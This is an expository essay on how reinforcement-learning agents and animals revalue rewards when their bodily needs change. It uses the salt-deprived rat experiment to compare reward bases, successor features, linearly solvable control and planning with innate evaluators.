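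Successful homeostatic agents are especially prone to this problem, because they stay away from the levels they would need to learn about. An agent can learn what an action does in a bodily condition only by being in that condition, but an animal can't sample fatal temperatures to find out that they are bad. Keramati and Gutkin discuss this under the heading "Stepping back from the brink". In their simulations, an agent with no prior knowledge started 30 units from its set point and moved one unit up or down at a time. In a million trials, it never strayed more than 40 units from the set point. Across 100,000 such agents, run for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61 units.

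This is a weakness for instant revaluation, although Keramati and Gutkin present it as a strength because the agent stays safe without having to explore danger. An agent that regulates itself well collects almost no experience of emergencies, so its values are least reliable when a mistake would do the most harm. The four-legged robots of Yoshida and colleagues began every episode within a sixth of a unit of their set point for each nutrient, and died only when they were a full unit away. Their nutrient levels could drift further during training, but a good forager's seldom would.

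Designers can easily fix this in simulation by starting many episodes in severe shortage. With a physical robot, that would mean repeatedly stranding it with a flat battery. An agent trained this way would also not have faced the rats' problem, because it would have experienced the need before the test.

### Scoring old experience under new needs

Designers can also prepare an agent for needs it has never had by relabelling its experience. A program rescores the agent's record of what happened as though the agent had been in a different condition. Relabelling depends on off-policy learning, in which an agent learns about one way of behaving from experience gathered while behaving in another.

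Schaul and colleagues used the idea for goals. They took a stored step, in which the agent was in state s, took action a and arrived in s′, paired it with a randomly chosen goal, and updated the value for that goal. The agent did not need to have been pursuing the goal at the time. Mankowitz, Žídek and colleagues (2018), in *Unicorn*, likewise built an agent that learns about several goals at once. For needs, the update would be:

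Q(s, a, h) ← Q(s, a, h) + α [ r(h, K) + γ max Q(s′, a′, h′) − Q(s, a, h) ]

The bracket is the usual prediction error. The program takes K from the record, chooses h freely, and calculates the reward r(h, K) from the drive formula. The "max" term is the value of the best next action a′. Eating changes the need, whereas a goal would stay the same, so the program must calculate the new level, h′ = h + K, before it looks up that value.

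An agent in the position of the Michigan rats has a record of 50 pairings of the salt lever with three units of salt, all at level 9, where the salt was worth −1. A program replays the pairings with h set to 4, where the salt is worth +3. With a starting value of 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, and counting only the immediate reward, the lever's value at level 4 climbs to 3 × (1 − 0.9⁵⁰), or about 2.98. Its value at level 9 stays close to −1. If the agent's salt level then drops to 4 for the first time, its stored values alone lead it to the lever the next time the lever appears, so it passes the rats' test.

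The agent can rescore its log only if three conditions hold. The log must show how much salt arrived, because an entry that holds only "−1" can't be scored again. The designer must know the reward for every need, including needs the agent has never had. And the log must contain the relevant events. The Michigan rats got their brine whatever they did, so an agent in their position would have plenty of salt in its log. The delivery robot has stayed away from its charging dock, so rescoring can't teach it what happens there.

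Another difficulty is that a need can affect what the agent can do as well as what it wants. Schaul and colleagues distinguish a new goal, which changes only the reward, from a new task, which can also change how the world responds to actions. Many bodily needs change both. The agents in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* have what the paper calls a vulnerable body, which means they have more trouble looking after themselves as their condition worsens. If a well-fed agent crosses the arena in ten steps and a starving agent would need thirty, a record of the first crossing is misleading about the second. A program can change the reward in the record, but it would need a model of the body to change the number of steps.

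Relabelling also doesn't remove the need for training. The agent in the example needed 50 updates for level 4, as many as if it had been short of salt and tasted the brine 50 times. It made these updates early, on a computer, at no risk to itself. That is a large practical gain, and it may be enough for a robot with a few known needs. But the updates prepare the agent only for the needs the designer included. If the designer later adds a need, moves a set point or corrects the reward, the program has to go back through the record and retrain the network.

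## Can values be stored so that a new need only changes their weights?

Relabelling takes so many updates because the agent mixes its needs into the values it stores. It could instead learn a separate value function for each kind of reward, with one predicting how much salt to expect from each lever and another predicting how much sugar. It would combine these predictions only when it has to act, multiplying each by a need weight, which is how much that kind of reward is currently worth, and adding the results. Millidge and colleagues call this design reward bases.

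### One value for each kind of reward

The design rests on a short piece of algebra. Suppose that the reward in state s is a weighted sum:

r(s) = m₁r₁(s) + m₂r₂(s)

Here r₁ is the amount of salt, r₂ is the amount of sugar, and m₁ and m₂ are the need weights. The value of s is the expected reward now and later, with distant rewards discounted:

V(s) = E[ r(s) + γ r(s′) + γ² r(s″) + … ]

Now put the weighted sum in place of each r, and collect the salt terms and the sugar terms:

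V(s) = m₁ E[ r₁(s) + γ r₁(s′) + … ] + m₂ E[ r₂(s) + γ r₂(s′) + … ] = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s)

So the value of a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of the separate values. This requires the weights to stay the same over the whole future that the sum covers, because otherwise we could not move them outside the brackets. It also requires E to be an average over what happens under one fixed policy, the same for salt as for sugar.

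The agent learns V₁ and V₂ with the ordinary temporal-difference rule, which it runs once with salt as the reward and once with sugar. A squirt of brine contains the same amount of salt whether or not the agent needs it, so both predictions stay correct when the need changes. For the three levers, they give these values:

| Lever | Predicted salt | Predicted sugar | Value at salt −1, sugar +1 | Value at salt +2, sugar +1 |
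|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | 1 | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Sugar | 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Changing one weight moves the salt lever from worst of the three to best before it next appears, and the other two levers keep their values. The agent with a single cached value needed four squirts of brine to raise the salt lever's value above zero.

Millidge and colleagues simulated the Michigan experiment with 100 lever presentations. Once the salt weight changed, only the agent with reward bases approached the salt lever. They set the salt weight in the test to 0.5 because that value matched the rats' behaviour, so the simulation does not predict how strongly the rats would respond. The change of sign is better justified, because if the weight follows van Swieten and Bogacz's measure of need, the desired level minus the current one, it turns positive in a depleted rat, even one that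 has never been depleted before. The model also assumes that rats are born with a separate value function for salt.

A second simulation modeled an experiment in which rats could press one lever for food and another for sucrose. Before the test, the rats ate their fill of one of the two. From the first trial, dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens was lower for the lever that led to that reward. The model reproduced this pattern, but only after its designers fitted two weights to eight measurements.

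### Do dopamine neurons keep rewards apart?

If the brain learns a separate value for each kind of reward, it also needs separate prediction errors, so some dopamine neurons should respond more to food and others more to drink. To test this, Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings by Lak and colleagues, the only suitable published data they knew of. A monkey saw one of five pictures, each predicting a certain amount of juice or banana. The dataset for this comparison has 19 neurons, all from one monkey.

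For seven of the 19 neurons, the response depended on the type of reward as well as on how much the monkey liked it. One neuron fired below its resting rate after the picture for the larger portion of banana, the monkey's second favourite of the five rewards. Neurons that responded strongly to the best juice did not tend to respond strongly to the best banana, though they should if all the neurons carried the same signal.

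Most of the neurons responded to a mixture of the two errors, which rules out the simplest version of the model, in which each reward has its own group of neurons. The team therefore simulated a network in which ten dopamine neurons each carried a random mixture, and it still learned the correct separate values. The evidence for separate learning is suggestive but comes from very few cells. The experiment also did not test reweighting, because the monkey wanted both juice and banana throughout.

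Rats trained on a food cue while full later show dopamine responses as if they had learned nothing. To account for this, a second version of the model multiplies each prediction error by the need weight. As in van Swieten and Bogacz's account, learning then slows as the need shrinks, and an agent that learned with a salt weight of zero has no stored salt value to reweight when it later needs salt. Engineers can leave this factor out so that the agent learns about every outcome at full speed.

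### What a fixed policy hides

Millidge and colleagues apply need weights to the learned values. They compare this design with an older one that also keeps several value functions but multiplies each reward by its need weight during learning. The two behave identically as long as needs stay constant. When a need changes, the older design's stored values still reflect the old weights, so they lag behind the change as any cached value would.

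Another related method is the successor representation, which Dayan proposed in 1993. For each state, it stores how often the agent can expect to visit every state from there, with later visits discounted. The agent calculates a state's value by multiplying these expected visits by the reward in each place and adding the results, so it can evaluate any reward function. However, the successor representation needs more memory than reward bases. In a simulated room of 36 squares with three kinds of object, it stored 36 × 36 = 1,296 numbers, while reward bases stored 36 × 3 = 108. The two methods earned about the same when the experimenters changed which object was valuable, and both did better than temporal-difference learning.

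Both also needed some retraining after each change. Millidge and colleagues attribute this to errors in the learned values, but the fixed policy is probably part of the reason too. If the delivery robot that keeps away from its charging dock had a separate prediction for charge, that prediction would be zero two streets from the dock, because under its present policy the robot always turns off before it gets there. Multiplying the prediction by a large weight would still give zero. The robot could predict charge only at the entrance, where a single action leads straight in.

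The rats did not have this problem because the brine came whatever they did, so the salt experiment is an easy case for reward bases. An agent that picks the best action under its reweighted values makes one round of improvements to its old policy. That can fall well short of the optimum if the new need calls for a longer sequence of different actions, so the claim in *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* that such an agent follows an optimal policy is too strong.

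### Several policies in store

Barreto and his co-workers at DeepMind dealt with this by having the agent keep predictions for several policies at once. Their method, which Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, present with the example of an animal that is sometimes hungry and sometimes thirsty, starts from the same weighted sum. They write the reward as φ · w, where φ (phi) is a list of outcome features, such as amounts of salt and sugar, and w is the list of weights. The dot means multiplying the lists item by item and adding up. The successor features of an action are the discounted amounts of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes the action and then follows policy π:

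ψ^π(s, a) = E[ φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + … ]

Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a) · w

With kinds of reward as features, this is the same calculation as reward bases. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) confirms that rewards themselves can serve as the features. What the agent stores in addition is a separate ψ for each of several policies. When its needs change, it multiplies all of them by the new w. It then scores each action by the policy that would make the most of it, and takes the action with the best score:

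π(s) = argmax over a of [ max over i of ψ^πᵢ(s, a) · w ]

This step is generalised policy improvement. Suppose the delivery robot has one policy for making deliveries and another for getting to the dock. Two streets from the dock, it still predicts no charge from following the delivery policy, but plenty from turning towards the dock and following the docking policy. When its battery is full, charge has no weight and the robot keeps delivering, but a low battery gives charge enough weight that it turns towards the dock. It can do this the first time its battery runs low, provided that it has already practised docking when it didn't need to charge.

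Barreto and colleagues proved that the combined policy is at least as good, in every state and for any new weights, as the best of the stored ones. It can be better than all of them, because it can follow one policy in one place and another elsewhere. Errors in the stored predictions weaken the guarantee. A second theorem limits how far the result can fall below the optimum:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × ( φmax × distance from w to the nearest trained weights + ε )

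Here φmax is the largest norm the feature list can have, and ε is the error in the predictions. The bound is useful when the new need is close to an old one, but not for a change as big as the rats'. Suppose the agent has trained only with salt at −1 and sugar at +1, and the salt weight jumps to +2. The distance between the old and new weights is then 3. With γ at 0.9, φmax at 1 and no prediction errors, the bound on the loss is 60, which is more than the difference between the best and worst possible results, about 45.

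Successor features did well when rewards changed abruptly. In one test, an agent moved through four rooms and picked up three kinds of objects. The experimenters redrew each kind's reward at random between −1 and +1 every 20,000 steps, for 250 rounds. Successor features earned more than twice as much reward as a rival method that also reused old policies, and the rival earned about twice as much as ordinary learning. This is harder than adapting to a need the agent can sense, because the agent had to work out the new weights from the rewards it received. In another test, a simulated arm trained on four targets also got better at reaching eight others.

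### Two doors

The guarantee is only relative to the agent's stored policies, and these can all miss the same better option. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. Behind door A it can take one unit of salt, written (1, 0), or one unit of sugar, (0, 1). Behind door B it can take (0.9, 0), (0, 0.9) or a mixed portion, (0.7, 0.7). The agent has trained one policy for salt alone and another for sugar alone. Now it needs both equally, so each weight is 0.5.

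| Door | Salt policy predicts | Sugar policy predicts | Value from stored policies | Best value available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | (0.9, 0) | (0, 0.9) | 0.45 | 0.7 |

The agent goes through door A and gets 0.5, although door B offers 0.7. If it started behind door B, it would immediately pick the mixed portion, because there it can compare the three portions directly. When choosing a door, it can evaluate only what its two old policies would do behind each one, and neither would take the mixture.

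An additional policy closes the gap if the agent knows which one to train. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) presents an algorithm that looks for the weights at which a different stored policy becomes the best. With a weight of w on salt and 1 − w on sugar, the salt policy is worth w and the sugar policy 1 − w. They are equal at w = 0.5, so the algorithm trains a new policy there and finds the mixture. The best stored policy now changes at w = 0.3 and w = 0.7. Training at those weights brings no improvement, so the algorithm stops with three policies.

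The three policies form a convex coverage set, which contains a best policy for every possible weighting. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva proved that generalised policy improvement over such a set is always optimal. Their proof covers only weights that are zero or positive, but a rat's salt weight can be negative. A designer can avoid negative weights by making "salt" and "no salt" two features, with amounts 1 and −1 for brine, and shifting the weight from one to the other.

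The difficulty is that the number of policies often grows exponentially with the number of features, as Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) note in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*. They reduce it with a second learned policy that picks the weights the agent uses in each state, which may differ from its real needs. Two stored policies are then enough for the two doors. In front of the doors, the agent uses weights of −0.7 for both salt and sugar. Door A scores −0.7 and door B −0.63, so it goes through B. Once inside, it switches to +0.7 for both and takes the mixture. The paper proves that, with a suitable set of policies, this method is optimal for every weighted sum and for some objectives that are not weighted sums. But the agent has to learn in advance which weights to use in each state, so part of the work moves from the stored policies to the policy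 that combines them.

### When solutions add up exactly

Reweighting stored best values can fail because the best value of a state involves a maximum. An agent that needs only salt can get 1 from the two doors, and so can an agent that needs only sugar. Averaging these two values gives 1, but an agent that needs both equally can get at most 0.7. *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) identifies this maximum as the reason optimal solutions do not generally combine in a simple way.

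Todorov (2009), in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, studied a class of problems in which the maximum disappears. A system moves by itself with default probabilities p(x′|x). A controller can change them to anything it likes, u(x′|x), but it pays a cost that grows with the difference between u and p. Each state also has a cost q(x), and so does each place where the task can end. Let v(x) be the lowest expected cost from x onwards, and let z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which Todorov calls the desirability of x. Then:

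z(x) = exp(−q(x)) × Σ p(x′|x) z(x′)

u*(x′|x) is proportional to p(x′|x) z(x′)

The first equation contains only a weighted sum, so the desirabilities of several problems can be added if the problems share the same default behaviour and state costs and differ only in their final costs. The sum is the exact solution to a new problem, and the agent can find it without further learning or planning.

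In the two-door example, suppose that by default the agent picks each door with equal chance, and each portion behind a door with equal chance. There are no penalties on the way, and we multiply the value of each portion by 10 so that it is large enough relative to the penalty for departing from the default. An agent that has stored one solution for each of the five portions needs only to add them up. Door A gets a desirability of e⁵, or about 148, and door B gets (e⁴·⁵ + e⁴·⁵ + e⁷)/3, or about 426. The agent therefore goes through door B 74% of the time. It doesn't choose door B more often because the added penalty for departing further from the default would exceed the gain.

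An agent that has stored only one solution for salt and one for sugar does less well. Todorov's rule adds exponentials of the final values, so a unit of salt alone gets a value of log(½e¹⁰ + ½e⁰), or about 9.3, and the mixed portion gets 7. The combined solution is optimal for an agent that would be satisfied with either salt or sugar, but wrong for an agent that needs some of both. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* presents the combined policy as optimal for a weighted sum of the rewards, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

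A commenter on the essay objected to adding policies at all. A driver at a junction may have one policy for turning left and another for turning right, but averaging the two steers the car somewhere between them. The objection holds for averaging actions, but not for adding values and then choosing the action with the highest total. If food lies to the left and water to the right, the values for left, straight on and right might be (1, 0, 0) for food and (0, 0, 1) for water. They add up to (1, 0, 1), so the agent never goes straight on.

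Todorov's controllers do mix policies, but the mixture changes from state to state. Each policy's share in a state is proportional to its weight times its desirability there, so the policy closer to its target takes over. He tested this on a simulated two-joint arm by combining controllers for two targets. The hand went to one target or the other, depending on where it started, and could switch if something pushed it on the way. With targets close together, the hand would aim between them. In the continuous-movement version of the theory, the two control signals do cancel at an exact tie, until a small disturbance breaks it. The commenter suggested picking one policy at random and staying with it. Another participant replied that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, do something similar when they let one motor plan through and suppress its competitors.

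*Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* uses the same mathematics to model the brain. Its agent has to find the path with the smallest total penalty through a tree of choices seven levels deep. The agent came close to that minimum with a single default policy that never changed, whereas a successor representation generally has to relearn its predictions as its policy changes.

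### One network for any reward

With successor features, someone has to decide which outcomes to track and which policies to train. Zero-shot reinforcement learning tries to remove both decisions. The agent trains without rewards and must then follow whatever reward function it receives, without further training. Researchers call these agents behaviour foundation models. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines them as agents that learn from reward-free experience of one fixed environment and can then immediately produce nearly optimal policies for a broad family of rewards.

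Much of this work goes back to the forward-backward representations that Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021. The agent learns its own features, B(s), to describe any state it might reach. It also learns F(s, a, z), which describes where it will go if it takes action a and then follows policy z. The vector z represents a task and serves as the need weights. As *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) explains, the value of an action is F(s, a, z) · z. During training, the agent draws task vectors at random and learns to behave well for each. One may amount to avoiding salt and another to seeking it. In the two-door problem, some random tasks would mix salt and sugar, so the agent could find the mixed portion before it needed it.

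*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) simplifies training by learning the features through next-state prediction, with an added term that keeps them from becoming too similar. Its results are competitive with those of more complex methods. *BFM-Zero* (2025) applies the forward-backward approach to a humanoid robot. Once the robot is trained, operators can give it a movement to copy or a reward to maximize without training it further.

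The agent still needs the right z. The usual method computes the new reward for a set of recorded states, then chooses the z for which φ(s) · z, the reward as the learned features express it, fits those values with the least squared error. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, found that this can go wrong even when the network has learned well. If only a few of the recorded states have a high reward, the fit mostly reflects the many that don't, and the agent can undervalue the states it should go to. Without changing the network, they instead adjust z to widen the gap between high-reward and low-reward states, while keeping it close to the least-squares answer.

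In a medium-sized maze, a simulated four-legged robot with a forward-backward model reached its goal in 77.5% of attempts with least squares and 88.8% with the adjusted z, but in one of the larger mazes its success rate fell from 51.5% to 45.7%. The adjustment improved results on 18 of 20 tasks in a benchmark with several kinds of simulated bodies, and on 42 of 45 tasks in a humanoid benchmark. An agent can therefore have good stored predictions and still behave badly because its weights are slightly off. The Michigan rats changed course without scoring any examples, presumably because their bodies supplied the weights.

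### What new weights cannot fix

If the new reward is an exact weighted sum of the learned features, least squares recovers it exactly, and a well-trained agent behaves optimally. Otherwise the weighted sum misses part of the reward. An agent whose features describe only places and movements can learn to go where the salt is, but it can't prefer the saltier of two drinks on the same table. Reward bases are more limited still, because the designer fixes the list of rewards before training starts. An agent that tracks salt and sugar has no prediction to reweight if it runs short of calcium. The guarantee in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* extends to rewards outside the stored features, but it weakens as those rewards get further from what the features can express.

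Some needs are not simple weighted sums. In van Swieten and Bogacz's formula, for example, an outcome is worth m × r − r²/2. A designer can accommodate this by storing r and r² as separate features with weights of m and −½, but that works only for one dose at a time. The agent also adds up outcomes over a whole future and assumes that its needs stay constant throughout. An agent that is two litres short of water will therefore rate a path past ten one-litre fountains about five times as highly as a path past two, though it can use only two litres. It can reweight after drinking, but by then it has already chosen the path. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) extends behaviour foundation models to objectives that are not sums of rewards, which may be a way to keep such an agent from valuing more water than it needs.

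A change in the world is harder to handle than a change of need. Successor features depend on both the agent's policy and its environment, so if a road closes, the predictions for every route along it are wrong, and changing the weights can't correct them. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, tested the two kinds of change separately. Their agents moved through a nine-by-nine grid in which each cell paid its own reward, and the experimenters could shuffle the cells so that any two might be neighbours. In a single layout, behaviour foundation models adapted to new rewards over six attempts. When the training included several layouts, their performance collapsed, because an agent that can't tell which layout it is in learns a policy that averages over all of them.

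The same thing happened, less drastically, with a simulated humanoid that had to copy recorded human movements. One model trained in normal conditions, and another trained across many strengths of wind and gravity. In familiar conditions, the first had an average joint-position error of 117.2 and the second did worse, at 132.7. In conditions outside both models' training, the second did much better, with an error of 151.6 compared with 194.7. Grigsby and colleagues then added a network that estimates the current conditions from the agent's recent movements and adds the estimate to the state. This reduced the second model's errors to 121.5 in familiar conditions and 145.9 in unfamiliar ones.

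That remedy matters for needs too, because a starving animal or a robot with a low battery may also move more slowly. New weights raise the value of going to the dock, but the robot's stored predictions still describe the journey of a fully charged robot.

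## How can a built-in evaluator judge the plans of a learned system?

An agent that plans relies less on stored predictions about its old habits. It has a *world model*, a learned simulator that predicts what would follow from each action, and uses it to compare courses of action before choosing one. If the delivery robot knew what a dock does, it could imagine driving there even though it has always turned off two streets earlier. But a planner that correctly predicts brine still has to find out that brine is now good. It needs a way to score imagined futures correctly for a need the agent has never had.

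### Planning with and without the reward rule

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, has the rules of chess built in, so it can tell whether any position it imagines is a win, even one nobody has ever reached. MuZero, another DeepMind program, starts without the rules. It learns to predict rewards from those it has received and uses these predictions to score imagined futures.

In the place of a Michigan rat, both kinds of planner would predict that brine follows the salt lever. The planner like AlphaZero could apply the true reward rule to "strong salt, sodium low" and get +2. The planner like MuZero would have learned about brine only from disgusting squirts, so it would most likely predict a reward of −1 and back away.

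Byrnes drew this distinction after a commenter challenged his first essay on the experiment, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), which presented the rats' behaviour as something reinforcement learning could not produce. The commenter argued that a simple planning agent would behave the same way. The agent would learn that the lever brings salt water, and once it was short of salt, its planner would conclude that salt water was rewarding. Byrnes answered that the planner would have no basis for this conclusion if it had learned about reward only by receiving it. It might assume that the new bodily condition made no difference, or at best become less certain and explore. The rats instead went eagerly to the lever. The commenter agreed, but pointed out that most planning algorithms they knew of can evaluate the reward function in any state. Byrnes then amended the essay to say that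 such an agent could do what the rats did.

Engineers can often provide this access, because they wrote the reward rule. Suppose the delivery robot's battery has a set point of 10, and its drive is the distance from that set point. The robot earns 3 points per parcel, gains a point for each unit its drive falls, and loses a point for each unit its drive rises. Its world model predicts that a delivery uses one unit of charge and that a trip to the dock ends with a full battery. At a charge of 9, the delivery is worth 3 − 1 = 2 and the dock is worth 1, so the robot delivers. At a charge of 2, the delivery is still worth 2, but the dock is worth 8. The robot goes to the dock the first time its battery runs low, without having trained at that level.

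The planner must also consider the right plan, because the evaluator can't approve one that the search never tries. AlphaZero's tree search takes many of its candidate moves from a learned policy, and a policy that has always avoided the dock may seldom suggest going there. Such programs usually reduce this problem by adding a bonus for moves they have rarely examined.

### A prediction that keeps the outcome's identity

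Dayan and Berridge apply the same reasoning to an animal that is only waiting for something to happen. Computational accounts had usually treated Pavlovian learning as a matter of cached values and reserved planning for the choice of actions. They argue that an animal can also use a model of the world to work out what a cue is worth. If h is the animal's current bodily condition, the value of a situation s is:

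V(s, h) = r(s, h) + Σ T(s, s′) r(s′, h) + Σ T²(s, s″) r(s″, h) + …

T(s, s′) is the probability that s′ follows s, and T²(s, s″) is the probability that the animal will be in s″ two steps after s. r(s, h) is the worth of situation s to an animal in condition h. This version leaves out discounting for simplicity. The salt lever is worth nothing in itself and brine always follows it, so its value is 0 + 1 × r(brine, h), which is −1 before the injections and +2 after them. If brine had followed only half the time, the value after the injections would be +1.

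The rats learned T in training, and the injections did not change it, so r has to be correct for a condition the animal has never been in. Dayan and Berridge say explicitly that the formula works only if the parts of the brain that supply r don't need to learn in the new condition. They acknowledge that nobody had yet proposed a full algorithm.

Dayan and Berridge also use the formula to reinterpret the κ model, which adjusts a cached value according to the state of the body. The animal has to know which outcome is coming and separate the immediate reward from everything after it. An animal that knows these things already has a small model of the world, so they regard the κ model as an approximation to planning that computes one step afresh and uses cached values for the rest.

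One simple kind of model goes back to Pavlov, who thought that a cue comes to activate some of the same brain regions as the outcome it predicts. The salt lever would then evoke something like the taste of salt, and whatever judges real tastes could judge the evoked one, without the animal having to search through possible futures. The cue doesn't produce a hallucination, though. When a hungry rat learns that another rat's arrival means food, it approaches and grooms the other rat but does not try to eat it.

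A prediction of this kind is useful only while it stays specific. Someone who smells cooking may feel hungry without knowing what the food is. Dayan and Berridge suggest that long training can make an animal's predictions similarly vague, so that a cue for one particular food signals only "something tasty". A built-in rule about salt could not evaluate such a prediction, so an animal might keep responding to a cue after the outcome had lost its value, even if it was still using a model.

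Later dopamine recordings fit the idea that some cue values change without further training. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) found in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* that rats' dopamine response to a food cue fell soon after they had eaten their fill, before the experimenters paired the cue with the food again.

### How could a fixed rule recognise salt?

A rat's planner probably can't compute r for an imagined outcome the way a chess program applies the rules of chess. Byrnes points out that an animal's reward depends on thousands of pain receptors, on hormones and on calculations in several brain regions, and it is hard to see how a brain could run all of this on an imaginary meal. Evolution could more easily have built in a short rule, such as "if sodium is low, salt is good", but it is hard to connect that rule to what the animal has learned.

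A rat's knowledge of the salt lever is a pattern of brain activity that formed during its lifetime. Its ancestors never saw a lever, so its genes can't contain a description of the pattern. In the discussion below his essay, Byrnes compares the learned world model to a huge collection of numbered, unlabeled items that get their meaning only from their connections to one another. For example, if item 5,785,238 is active, item 6,873,298 probably is too. The collection contains nothing that a built-in rule could use to identify the item that stands for salt.

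Engineers face the same problem when a world model predicts its own internal codes instead of sensor readings, as many modern ones do. The drive formula needs a battery level, but the model might output 500 numbers whose meaning nobody knows.

Byrnes describes the problem as one of communication between two parts of the brain. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems*, he calls them the *learning subsystem* and the *steering subsystem*. He thinks the learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, makes up more than 90% of the brain and learns from scratch. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists mostly of innate circuits. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls this a remarkable synthesis. Its author suggested in 2016 that evolution equipped the brain with many specialised cost functions that train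 different parts of the cortex.

In the 2020 essay, Byrnes considered three ways the steering subsystem might learn that the animal expects salt. The most direct would be to read the expectation from the cortex. Many neuroscientists think the cortex constantly predicts its own inputs, so it should contain a prediction of the signal from the salt taste buds, and evolution could have connected that prediction to the steering subsystem. Byrnes had found no independent evidence for such a connection, and he did not think the cortex's outputs carry this kind of information. By 2022 he was more firmly against the idea.

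Alternatively, the cortex might learn to report its expectations. It could have an output line reserved for salt and receive a reward whenever it sent a signal down that line while the animal was tasting salt. Thinking of salt uses much of the same activity as tasting it, so the thought would come to trigger the signal too. Byrnes worried that the cortex might also learn to send the signal whenever the body was short of salt, no matter what the animal was thinking about. He later decided this objection was weaker, because false reports would lead to corrections.

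He preferred a third arrangement, in which a small separate learner predicts the taste. This *short-term predictor* receives inputs from many neurons in the cortex and produces a single number, p, its estimate of how much salt is about to arrive. In its simplest form, it would work like this:

p = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α (salt − p) xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the activity of pattern i, wᵢ is the weight the predictor gives it, and "salt" is the signal from the taste buds a moment later. If only the pattern for the salt lever matters and α is 0.1, its weight reaches 0.995 after 50 pairings. Patterns for the chamber walls gain some weight from each squirt, but lose it during the long periods when the rat sees the walls but gets no brine.

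The taste buds solve the labelling problem because their connection to the brain is innate, so the predictor can always identify the salt signal. Whatever pattern the rat forms for the lever, the predictor will learn to recognize it. The same pattern is active when the rat merely expects or remembers the brine, so the predictor responds then too.

Byrnes liked this arrangement because the predictor would learn quickly and because it roughly matched what he had read about the amygdala. He has since changed the proposed location more than once, most recently to a circuit that includes the anterior insula, so the anatomy is less certain than the mechanism. He also came to see less difference between a separate predictor and a cortex that earns rewards for its reports, although the two would learn at different speeds.

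### The same prediction, a different response

Byrnes later marked the 2020 essay as outdated and replaced it with *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*. The newer account describes two kinds of prediction about the animal's current thought. One estimates *valence*, a single number for how good or bad the thought is overall, and serves as a value function. The other kind comes from hundreds of short-term predictors, which estimate particular events in the body, such as a salty taste or nausea. The steering subsystem combines all these predictions with signals about the state of the body and returns the actual valence. If that valence is positive, the animal goes ahead with the thought.

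During training, the salt predictor learns to respond to the lever. The steering subsystem receives the signals "salt is coming" and "sodium is normal" and returns negative valence, so the rat turns away.

After the injections, the lever appears and the salt predictor responds as it did the day before, because nothing has happened to change it. But the steering subsystem now receives "salt is coming" together with "sodium is low", and its innate rule for that combination returns positive valence. The rat goes to the lever, though it has learned nothing new about the lever or the brine. Byrnes thinks evolution favored such a rule because an animal that had to learn about salt deficiency by trial and error might die of it.

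The valence estimate complicates this because, if it learned from 50 disgusting squirts, it should still be strongly negative when the lever appears. Byrnes assumes that the steering subsystem sometimes adopts the learned estimate and sometimes overrules it, and here it must overrule it. If the learned estimate is −1 and the innate response is +2, simply adding them would also make the lever attractive. With a weaker need, the outcome would depend on how the brain combines the two, which Byrnes does not specify.

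An animal can also adjust to a changed need through the valence estimate itself. A rat can sense thirst, so if it has drunk sugar water while thirsty, it can learn that sugar water is especially good when it is thirsty. This is the same method as giving an agent its needs as an input, and it has the same limitation, so Byrnes doubts that the rats in the salt experiment relied on it.

Byrnes proposes that the valence estimate reaches further ahead than the short-term predictors, because valence travels back through many steps while most bodily predictions fade within seconds. Suppose your crush will go out with you only if you find a proper job, and two months later you are spell-checking a cover letter. The prospect still motivates you to finish it, but your heart doesn't race as it would if they walked into the room. The short reach of bodily predictions would limit instant revaluation to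 outcomes that seem close at hand. Byrnes uses this limit to explain why rats sometimes need to taste an outcome in their new condition before they will work for it.

Short-term predictors resemble reward bases, except that a reward base assumes the agent's usual policy. In Byrnes's account, the predictor responds to the animal's thoughts, which can include plans the animal has never carried out. Two streets from the dock, the delivery robot's reward base for charge was zero, but a predictor that responded to the plan "drive to the dock and plug in" could output a high value there.

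Byrnes objects to using the word "model" for both halves of this system, as he thinks Dayan and Berridge do. The cortex learns that jumping into a lake will make you cold and wet and ruin your phone, whereas the rule about salt makes no such predictions. He compares the rule to a line in company software that attaches a certain form if the firm has an office in Texas. In the equation above, T would come from the learning subsystem and r from the steering subsystem.

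Another reader imagined the reverse process, in which the body's shortages give every known food a score and the brain then looks for a realistic way to get one near the top. Byrnes thinks it more likely that the planner suggests one option at a time and the steering subsystem responds to each. He points out that a very hungry person tends to eat the first available food that comes to mind, without going through a long list of better foods that aren't in the house. An evaluator that works this way doesn't need a list of the possible options.

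### Why thinking about salt can't be the reward

In the first version of the 2020 essay, a salt-deprived rat received a reward for imagining the taste of salt. Commenters pointed out that this can't be right, because a rat rewarded for as long as it thought about salt would do best to sit still and keep thinking about it.

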